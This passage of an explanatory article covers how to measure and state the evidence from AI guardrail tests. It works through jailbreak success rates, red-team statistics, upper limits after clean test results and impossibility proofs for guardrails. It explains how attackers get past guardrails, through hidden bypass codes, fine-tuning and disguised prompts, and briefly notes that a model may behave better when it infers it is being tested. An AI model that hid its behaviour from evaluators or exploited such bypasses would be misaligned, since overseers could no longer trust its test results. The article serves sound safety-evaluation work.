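| 10 | 44% | 13% |
| 50 | 95% | 51% |

The gap between the models also depends on the number of attempts. Gemini's rate is about four times Astra's with one attempt but less than twice Astra's with 50. The prompt-injection rates that iAfrica reported from the same tracker are based on up to 15 attacks, so they are not directly comparable with these rates.

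Real attempts are not independent. If 5.7% of attacks always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who repeated one attack ten times would still have a 5.7% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 44%, as the adaptive tests suggest. On a live service, the developer might also close the account after the third attempt. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how quickly small rates can grow, but the true ten-attempt rate could be higher or lower.

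Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming competitions, and one set of totals shows how much the success rate per attempt can differ from the rate per attacker. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% got past a model's safeguards. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, about 94% of people who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once.

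Some of the others may have sent only a few messages. Skill and the choice of target probably matter too. In the November competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. A developer worried about many casual users would want to know the 26% figure, while one worried about a single expert would learn more from the best participants' results.

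### What to publish about the scoring

The report should print the scoring rule word for word, with a few borderline answers and the decision on each. It should also explain how the testers counted blank answers, garbled text and technical errors, since leaving these out of the total changes the rate. Bin Safi proposes that researchers name the exact grader, give the number of answers in every category, and report the compliance rate beside the non-refusal rate, all of which would take almost no extra work.

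Two people should independently grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model or guardrail produced them. A random sample would consist mostly of obvious refusals, so it is better to sample separately from the answers that the main grader called refusals, partial answers and successes, then weight the results to match the full set. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85.0% of one small sample and 78.9% of another. The corresponding values of Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that adjusts for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, were 0.80 and 0.70.

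Agreement within each category is more informative than the overall figure. Human labels matched the reference grader's on less than half of the answers it had labeled evasions. If 20 of 1,000 answers are clear failures and graders disagree about another 30, the report can give a range of 2% to 5% instead of a single number.

For repeated attacks, the report should give the success rate per attempt, the share of attackers who succeeded at least once, and the number of attempts each attacker made. It should define an attempt, because a forty-turn conversation takes much more work than a single message. Developers should also keep the label for each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved data from earlier studies was not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

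## How much a clean test result proves

A test that records no failures does not show that a guardrail never fails. Even if the testers scored every answer correctly, they may have been lucky in the prompts they tried. Luck can more easily explain a clean result when the testers ran few independent trials or when the harm is rare.

### The upper limit when nothing fails

The harm rate, written *p*, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, yields an output scored as harmful. The chance that one trial is harmless is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent trials are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the harm rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

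(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 trials the limit is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel, and found upper limits from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

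For 520 prompts with no failures, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. A developer who wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes this option for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit for 520 prompts rises to 0.88%.

This limit means only that a guardrail with a higher harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as an estimate of the harm rate, or think there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below it. To calculate such a probability, testers have to start with a view of which rates were plausible before the test.

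That starting view can matter more than the data. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans easier to read. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues then assumed that the new agent was probably much like the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. From the same 167 patients, they estimated a risk of 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.11%.

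A developer could do the same with results from an earlier version of a guardrail, but the estimate will be too optimistic if the starting assumption is. The plain upper limit doesn't depend on that assumption, so the report should give it first and state the assumption behind any lower estimate.

The upper limit can also mislead when someone uses it in another calculation. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%, while using the researchers' best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. The limit seemed the more cautious figure, but it made a real warning look less serious. A company could make the same mistake with an account monitor that has never raised a false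 alarm. If it assumes the highest plausible false alarm rate, it will take the monitor's first alert less seriously than it should.

### How often an unsafe guardrail passes

By the same formula, a guardrail with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing a 520-prompt test with no failures. The hypothetical service described earlier receives 100 harmful requests a day. If those requests were like the test prompts, this guardrail would let one through about every ten days.

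Kaur calls this false certification and calculates its probability for a range of harm rates and test sizes:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 at 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 at 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight public test suites Kaur looked at are large enough for a rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. The largest has 2,100 items, but it is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge and does not try to get harmful answers from a model.

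Showing that a new guardrail is better than an old one takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on the harm rate of either. Suppose the new version cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%, although a clean result on them could be good evidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 1%.

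### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur measures how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs, which an upper limit doesn't show. Her measure, the "evidential ceiling", is the largest factor by which a single result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget.

The calculation starts with two hypotheses. If risk is elevated, the harm rate is *p*_u, and if risk is acceptable, it is a lower rate, *p*_s. Kaur usually makes the second rate half the first, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Take rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure is 59.4% if risk is elevated and 77.1% if it is acceptable. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

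[(1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s)]^*n* = (0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean that a clean result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it would be evidence for neither. The reader multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it. If the odds were even before the test, a ratio of 0.77 would change them to 0.77 to 1, lowering the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%.

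The same test is much more informative about a common harm. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.073, and the probability of elevated risk falls from 50% to 7%.

Kaur reports evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The clean result provides 0.38 bits in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Bits from independent trials add up, so tests of different sizes are easy to compare.

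Before running a test, a developer can turn the formula round to find how many prompts it will need. If *τ* is the target likelihood ratio, then:

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*_u)/(1 − *p*_s)] ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*_u − *p*_s)

With the acceptable rate set at half the elevated one, a clean result needs this many independent prompts behind it:

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
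|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should allow the release only if the odds of elevated risk are below 1 in 100. A regulator that starts from even odds needs the evidence in the bottom row. One that was already fairly confident in the system could accept weaker evidence.

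Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, which limits how much a clean result can prove. That many clean trials can halve the odds of elevated risk only if the elevated rate is at least 1.4 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio would be 0.61, which would lower a 50% probability of elevated risk to 38%. Kaur argues that when the elevated rate is below 1.4 in 100,000, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates.

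Testers can't make the same results prove more by reprocessing them, but they can test for a more common failure. For example, they could count any useful step towards a weapon as a failure, instead of only a complete set of instructions. This broader failure should happen more often, so a clean result would be more informative. Since complete instructions would also count as a useful step, an upper limit on the rate of the broader failure applies to the narrower one too.

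### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that when harm is common, a clean result can be at least as informative as one failure. The table compares the two outcomes for a 520-prompt test. I calculated the 0.2% row with her formula.

| Elevated harm rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits towards acceptable | 0.25 bits towards elevated |
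| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards elevated |

If the elevated failure rate is 0.01%, a tester would expect no failures in 520 prompts whether the risk is elevated or acceptable, so a clean result provides almost no evidence either way. A single failure is unlikely in both cases but almost twice as likely if the risk is elevated, so it provides almost one bit of evidence for elevated risk.

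The top row is less dramatic than it looks because a single failure there also counts in the guardrail's favour. A guardrail with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. Kaur notes that the evidence from a single failure changes direction, but her abstract says that a clean result outweighs a single failure, which gives the impression that the two conflict. In a test of this size, a single failure counts against the guardrail but weighs less than a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

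The comparison also concerns only how often the guardrail fails. If the guardrail must block every request of some kind, as with Anthropic's prohibited cyber activities, one confirmed failure means it doesn't meet the requirement, however many other tests come back clean.

### Prompts that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent prompts, but testers often write many versions of the same request. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the prompts in AdvBench with one another. Over 45% were nearly identical to another prompt by a strict measure of similarity, and only about 11% were unique by a looser one. In an equally large sample of school maths problems, nearly 94% were unique by the looser measure. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts contained only 60 distinct requests. If a guardrail treated every version of a request alike, a clean result would amount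 to 60 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 5%.

Most guardrails will respond somewhat differently to different versions, so the true figure would be somewhere between 60 and 520. Survey statisticians estimate it with the effective sample size:

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster of similar ones, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a cluster agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. If testers write 520 prompts in clusters of about 25, and *ρ* is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the test provides about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts.

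Correlations in real benchmarks can be much stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and the average *ρ* was about 0.9. Its roughly 5,000 questions carried as much information as about 130 independent ones, which widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. By contrast, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that its 200 harmful queries carried as much information as 162 independent ones, so the usual margin of error was only about 11% too narrow.

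In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found that standard methods can overstate the number of independent attack prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. They used four sets of attacks on two small models, so other tests may fall outside that range.

Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because every prompt had the same outcome. They have to take it from an earlier version of the guardrail that sometimes failed, or assume a cautiously high value. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for the upper limit, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends publishing the ordinary limit together with one from a statistical model that accounts for the clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared ways of calculating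 margins of error for clustered questions and found that only a model of this kind gave ranges that contained the true value as often as they should.

Repeating the same prompt creates clusters too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined AI models that rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Repeating one item cannot raise its effective sample size above 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between repeats. If *ρ* is 0.5, even a million repeats would provide no more information than two independent trials.

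Repeating prompts is still useful for finding those that fail only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 varied answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. A test that takes one answer per prompt can therefore come back clean even if many of the prompts would eventually fail.

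Readers need to know whether a failure rate refers to prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% range for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. The failure rate per answer is closer to what a customer would want to know, because users receive answers.

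### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

Adaptive attacks make prompts even more dependent on one another, since each prompt builds on the response to the last. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts. A second independent trial requires a different attacker, or a fresh run of an automated one, with nothing carried over from the first.

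The choice of unit can greatly change the result. The ransomware requirement suggested earlier called for 60 campaigns without a success. If each campaign involved 100 prompts, a developer who counted prompts would have 6,000 trials and an upper limit of 0.05%. Counting campaigns gives a limit of 4.9%, which is the relevant figure because the requirement concerns the chance that an attacker with a given amount of time and money will succeed.

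By the same formula, one clean campaign gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing. But a campaign can still provide far more evidence than a prompt, because a skilled attacker is much more likely to expose a weak guardrail. Kaur adapts the likelihood ratio by replacing the two harm rates with *q*₁, the chance that the campaign succeeds if risk is elevated, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds if risk is acceptable. If these are 90% and 10%, the ratio for one clean campaign is:

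(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.11

One such clean campaign provides about 3.2 bits of evidence against elevated risk, as much as a tester would get from about 4,400 clean prompts if the elevated harm rate were 1 in 1,000. Three independent, clean campaigns of this kind would reduce the odds of elevated risk by a factor of more than 700.

A clean result is evidence only to the extent that the red team is more likely to succeed against a weak guardrail than against an acceptable one. If it would succeed 90% of the time against a weak guardrail and 85% of the time against an acceptable one, five clean campaigns provide only 2.9 bits of evidence, less than the better procedure provides from one. Experts with unlimited time could easily have success rates this close, given that the AI Security Institute's testers found jailbreaks in every leading system they examined. A developer who publishes only its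 red team's success rate against weak systems has reported *q*₁ but omitted the success rate against acceptable systems, which the calculation also requires. Kaur chose all these percentages to illustrate the method, and they don't describe any real red team.

### The need for a positive control

A clean result can also mean that the test was incapable of finding a failure. To rule this out, testers need a positive control, which is a system known to be unsafe that they put through the same procedure. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were when a trial reports no harmful effects, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

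The fixed attack that never worked on an undefended GPT-5 Mini would have failed this check, and so would the Llama grader in Bin Safi's study. Anthropic's automated red team would have passed, because it often succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8.

A positive control also helps estimate *q*₁. The same red team attacks the control with the same tools, time and scoring rule, preferably without knowing which system is which. If it succeeds in nine campaigns out of ten, the best estimate is 90%, but the lower 95% limit is only about 61%. With a *q*₁ of 61% and a *q*₀ of 10%, a clean campaign against the real guardrail would provide 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.2. A developer who wants to claim the larger figure has to run more campaigns against the control.

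The control shouldn't be too easy to break. Breaking a model with no guardrails shows only that the testers can ask a harmful question and that the grader can recognise a harmful answer. A guardrail with a weakness that takes some effort to find would be a more convincing control. An old classifier whose jailbreak the developer has since fixed would work, as long as the testers don't already know the jailbreak. Kaur observes that AI developers routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models.

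*q*₀ is harder to measure, because measuring it requires a system already known to be acceptable, and a developer who could confidently identify one would have little need for the test. Kaur solves this by assuming a high value for *q*₀, which can only make the evidence look weaker than it is. With a *q*₁ of 90%, raising *q*₀ from 10% to 50% reduces the value of a clean campaign from 3.2 bits to 2.3. That is still useful, but a clean campaign is worth almost nothing if testers can't rule out a *q*₀ near 90%.

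### How well Kaur's argument holds up

Kaur's contribution is to show AI developers how to work out, before they run a test, what a clean result would allow them to claim. She does not claim that the mathematics is new. She traces the rule for zero failures to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and Winkler and colleagues also cite a 1981 paper by Louis. The formula's age is an advantage because statisticians have had four decades to find fault with it, and anyone can check the results on a calculator.

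The harm rates are a weaker part of the argument. Kaur took them from the few published estimates and describes her choices as "defensible rather than authoritative". Nobody can look up a guardrail's true harm rate to calculate how good a test of it would be. A developer can avoid this problem by starting from the requirement instead. If the maximum acceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the test has to be able to detect a guardrail that fails more often than that.

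Setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated one is also a choice, but with a lower one, rare harms would still need far more prompts than public benchmarks contain. When the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, reducing the odds tenfold takes 4,602 prompts. It would take about 2,560 if the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated one, and about 2,300 if it were zero.

Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company that could gain customers if people lost faith in existing tests. This is more of a concern for her choice of assumptions than for her arithmetic. But she also argues at length that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms, which someone trying to discredit them would not emphasise.

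Her ceiling of 100,000 trials looks low for automated testing. In Anthropic's bounties, one version of its classifiers faced 695,000 attempts. But those attempts were far from independent, and writing 100,000 different harmful requests is much harder than sending 100,000 prompts.

New statistical methods challenge this limit more directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which the tester collects answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then corrects for the difference. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

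Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of rare events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them more often. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the compute used for training. That figure comes from the setting where the events were easiest to verify, and the models were small by current standards (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters). On the smaller model, estimates for the rarest events could be wrong by a factor of about 16.

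*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe copy. It uses signals from inside the model to periodically shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also steers the model towards harmful answers, in order to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the harm rate. Ordinary sampling usually gives a minimum of zero because it finds no harmful answers. A higher minimum can show that a model is unsafe, but the true rate may be above the minimum, so a low one can't show that the model is safe.

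Kaur accepts that a more efficient way of finding rare failures would move her boundary, and for some tests these methods appear to do so. But the methods of Angell, Yang and Liu require access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders rarely get. They also estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword their harmful requests without trying to evade the guardrails, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so even a precise estimate for the original wording would have badly understated the risk posed by that request.

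Kaur's limits still apply to a tester who can only send prompts and read the answers. Suppose a developer reports no harmful outputs from 520 independent prompts, and a positive control has shown that the test could detect failures. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. If the requirement allows only 1 failure in 10,000, the result is close to useless, because a guardrail that failed ten times that often would still have a 59% chance of passing.

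## What no amount of testing can confirm

Running more prompts gives a tighter limit on the harm rate, but only for prompts drawn in the same way and sent to the same system. Attackers choose their prompts and developers keep changing their systems, so the limit may not hold in use. Mathematical proofs also show that, for some policies, no guardrail can avoid every mistake. Some controls, however, are simple enough that a developer can prove what they do without sampling.

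### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Suppose a programmer adds a nine-digit maintenance code to a chatbot and forgets to remove it. Any message containing the code switches off the guardrail, so someone who knows it gets a harmful message through on the first try. There are a billion possible codes, so a harmful message with nine random digits in it gets through one time in a billion. A tester who sends 100,000 such messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the code, and would need to send about three billion for a 95% chance.

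If a service received a million of these random messages a day, one would get through about every three years, but if 100 people a day used the code to make a harmful request, all 100 requests would get through.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) expresses this as a formula. The expected loss per request is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*, where *α* is the probability that a request comes from an attacker, *σ* is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output, and *λ* is the smallest loss that such an output causes. The formula doesn't include the guardrail's average error rate, so a developer can lower that rate without reducing the damage from attackers.

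Real weaknesses rarely look like a secret code, but attackers can learn about them from a leak or an online forum, or find them by searching, as Nasr and colleagues did with the MELON defence.

Red-team campaigns are better evidence because they sample attackers instead of prompts, but they may miss a rare attacker who can get past the guardrail. If one attacker in 10,000 knows a trick that works, 60 campaigns by randomly chosen attackers have only a 0.6% chance of including one who knows it. Once that person posts the trick online, almost anyone can use it, and the success rate jumps even though the guardrail has not changed. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a requirement state the tolerated error rate together with the pattern of use and the adversary it applies to.

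### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a famous result in logic to prove that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. IEEE Security & Privacy published the paper in May 2026, and NIST, where Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced the proof in June 2026.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of rules is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine could list the rules, some true statements can't be proved from them. Adding one of those statements as a new rule doesn't help, because the larger set has unprovable truths of its own. NIST compares guardrails to such a set of rules. A developer can add a rule to block a new jailbreak, but some other prompt will get around the enlarged set.

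Vassilev assumes that AI systems work by computation and that a prompt can be a string of any length. A policy blocks infinitely many of these strings, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev's proof also uses a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

These statements have the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

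A program could search through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program prints that *x* and stops. Writing down *n* takes only 20 bits if *n* is a million, and the rest of the program stays the same length however large *n* is. For a large enough *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits. If it printed an *x*, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*, and the statement the checker accepted would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never ends. There are therefore truths about blocked prompts that the checker can't verify.

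This part of the argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof does not support Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy blocks, so the guardrail already stops them.

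A guardrail can block a message without proving anything about it, and a guardrail that blocks every message can't be evaded. To support the conclusion, the proof would have to show that the guardrail can't recognise some harmful prompts, and that it lets through whatever it doesn't recognise. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which cites Vassilev, uses a similar argument for a more modest claim about what formal systems can verify. It attributes the limit to a mismatch between how much a formal system can describe and how much information a single case contains.

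According to NIST, there will always be a prompt that defeats an AI system's guardrails. That may well be true of current chatbots, but the best evidence for it is that skilled testers keep finding such prompts.

### What mathematicians have shown about guardrails

Amer and colleagues prove a more precise theorem without relying on Vassilev's argument. They treat a guardrail as a program that reads the prompt and the model's output and always decides whether to block or pass the output. If the model can produce any finite text, a guardrail that never wrongly blocks or wrongly passes an output exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly classify every possible text in a finite time.

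A ban on fifty particular phrases is decidable, so a developer can enforce it perfectly. People could still get around it by choosing other words, so a guardrail can pass verification with a mathematical guarantee and still be useless for its purpose.

Whether a program will ever perform some forbidden action, such as deleting a user's files, is undecidable in general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2, one after another, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper was written. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but that doesn't prove it is safe. A guardrail that could correctly classify every program of this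 general kind could also determine whether any computation will eventually stop, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do that.

For an undecidable policy, every guardrail misclassifies infinitely many outputs, but the developer can choose which kind of mistake it makes. A guardrail can block every forbidden output. If it does, it will also block infinitely many permitted ones, however good the engineering.

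Infinitely many mistakes may still be rare, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and found that the difficult cases are adversarial, not typical. A guardrail could therefore work very well in ordinary use despite the theorem.

Real models also have a maximum output length, so a finite list of every forbidden text would in principle be a perfect guardrail. No one could write out such a list, because even messages of exactly 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, number about 10^143. A shorter program might do the same job, but the theorem gives no general method for finding one. Vassilev similarly argues that current models accept a finite amount of text in one prompt, but that there are far too many possible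 prompts for anyone to test them all.

Developers also want to know how hard it is to find a prompt that gets through. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, there are language models for which no efficient filter can catch every dangerous prompt, and attackers can easily construct the prompts that get through. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the result on input filtering applies when the filter uses substantially less computation than the model it guards. Intuitively, a powerful model can decode a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot.

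This result is more worrying than Vassilev's for the many developers who use small classifiers to save time and money. But it shows only that such models exist, and a developer would need further evidence to know whether its own model is one of them.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) covers guardrails that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Its computer-checked proof shows that such a guardrail can't make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts alone and makes similar changes to similar prompts. In a series of prompts that gradually become more dangerous, there is a threshold at which they count as unsafe. The guardrail leaves prompts just below the threshold unchanged, and because it can't suddenly start making large changes, it must leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged too.

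This first result is about a borderline prompt, which may not be very dangerous. Bhatt and colleagues prove that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if the danger rises steeply enough past the threshold. They list several controls that the theorem doesn't cover, including output filters, blocklists and classifiers that reject a prompt outright, so it doesn't apply to most of the guardrails described earlier, such as Fable 5's classifiers.

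None of these theorems measures how much harm a successful prompt would do, so a developer still has to investigate that separately.

### Vassilev's advice to developers

Vassilev's practical advice is sensible even if the proof doesn't support his broadest claim. He recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating guardrails to resist them, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

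A red team that finds and fixes ten jailbreaks has made the next one harder to find, at least for attackers who would have used the same ten, but it hasn't shown that there are no more. Testers can estimate how hard the next one is to find with a particular method of attack, as FAR.AI did, but they can't confirm that no working prompt exists.

The last part of Vassilev's advice, to limit what attackers get if they succeed, matters most against well-funded attackers such as government intelligence services, because a developer can still do this even if it cannot make an attack too expensive for them.

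### Changes to the system

A test result applies to the version and configuration that the testers used. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* cites work by a Stanford laboratory in which fine-tuning attacks, which give an existing model further training, bypassed Claude Haiku's guardrails in 72% of cases and GPT-4o's in 57%. Those models are old, but any customer who fine-tunes a model creates a new version, and the developer's tests of the original may be weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

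Much smaller differences can matter too, as Fable 5.1's results through the API and on claude.ai showed. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-management company 1Password, told Help Net Security that changes to a model, its instructions or an agent's setup should automatically trigger a set of attack tests.

Developers can sometimes use an old version's test results to put an upper limit on a new version's harm rate. Suppose the old version's harm rate was below 0.57%, and on the same kind of prompts, the two versions differ in whether their output is harmful at most 0.5% of the time. The new version's harm rate is then below 1.07%. This limit is useful for ordinary traffic, but an attacker may be able to find prompts within that 0.5% and send only those.

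A model may also behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it, so good behaviour in a test may not continue in ordinary use.

### Controls that a developer can prove

Some controls work regardless of what anyone types. If an AI agent has no connection to the internet, no prompt can make it upload a stolen file. Vassilev's definition of guardrails is broad enough to include controls on infrastructure and on an agent's actions, but his proof does not show that these controls must fail.

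Amer and colleagues describe a design for which they can prove an exact guarantee. The developer lists the actions a program could take, such as operating system calls or device commands, and marks some as forbidden. A separate program, called a monitor, checks each action just before it happens. If the action is forbidden, the monitor stops the program. Otherwise it allows the action.

The monitor is guaranteed to prevent every forbidden action and never to stop a program that hasn't tried to take one. This is true for every possible program, including one written by an attacker who knows exactly how the monitor works. The proof is short because checking whether an action is on a finite list always gives a correct answer in finite time.

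No guardrail can always predict whether a program will take a forbidden action, but a monitor can still block the action because it can wait until the program is about to act. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions at the boundary of the system instead of judging the text of a request in advance.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can name the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one in time. If a programmer leaves open a route to the internet that bypasses the monitor, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the system. The proof is also about a mathematical model of a monitor, so a bug in the real software could break the guarantee. For critical components, developers can sometimes prove that the software itself is correct, as researchers have done for an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls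 a computer's hardware.

Even a perfect monitor doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions. A coding assistant might have permission to write files but not to use the network. It could write malicious code into a file, and an employee could later run that code on another computer. To prevent this, the monitor would have to judge the file's contents before the assistant delivers it. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can do this perfectly when the policy on those contents is undecidable. However, if the other computer has its own monitor, that monitor can block the code's forbidden actions as it runs.

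With an allow-list, the developer lists the permitted actions and the monitor blocks everything else. This is usually safer than listing forbidden actions, because an action that nobody thought of is blocked by default.

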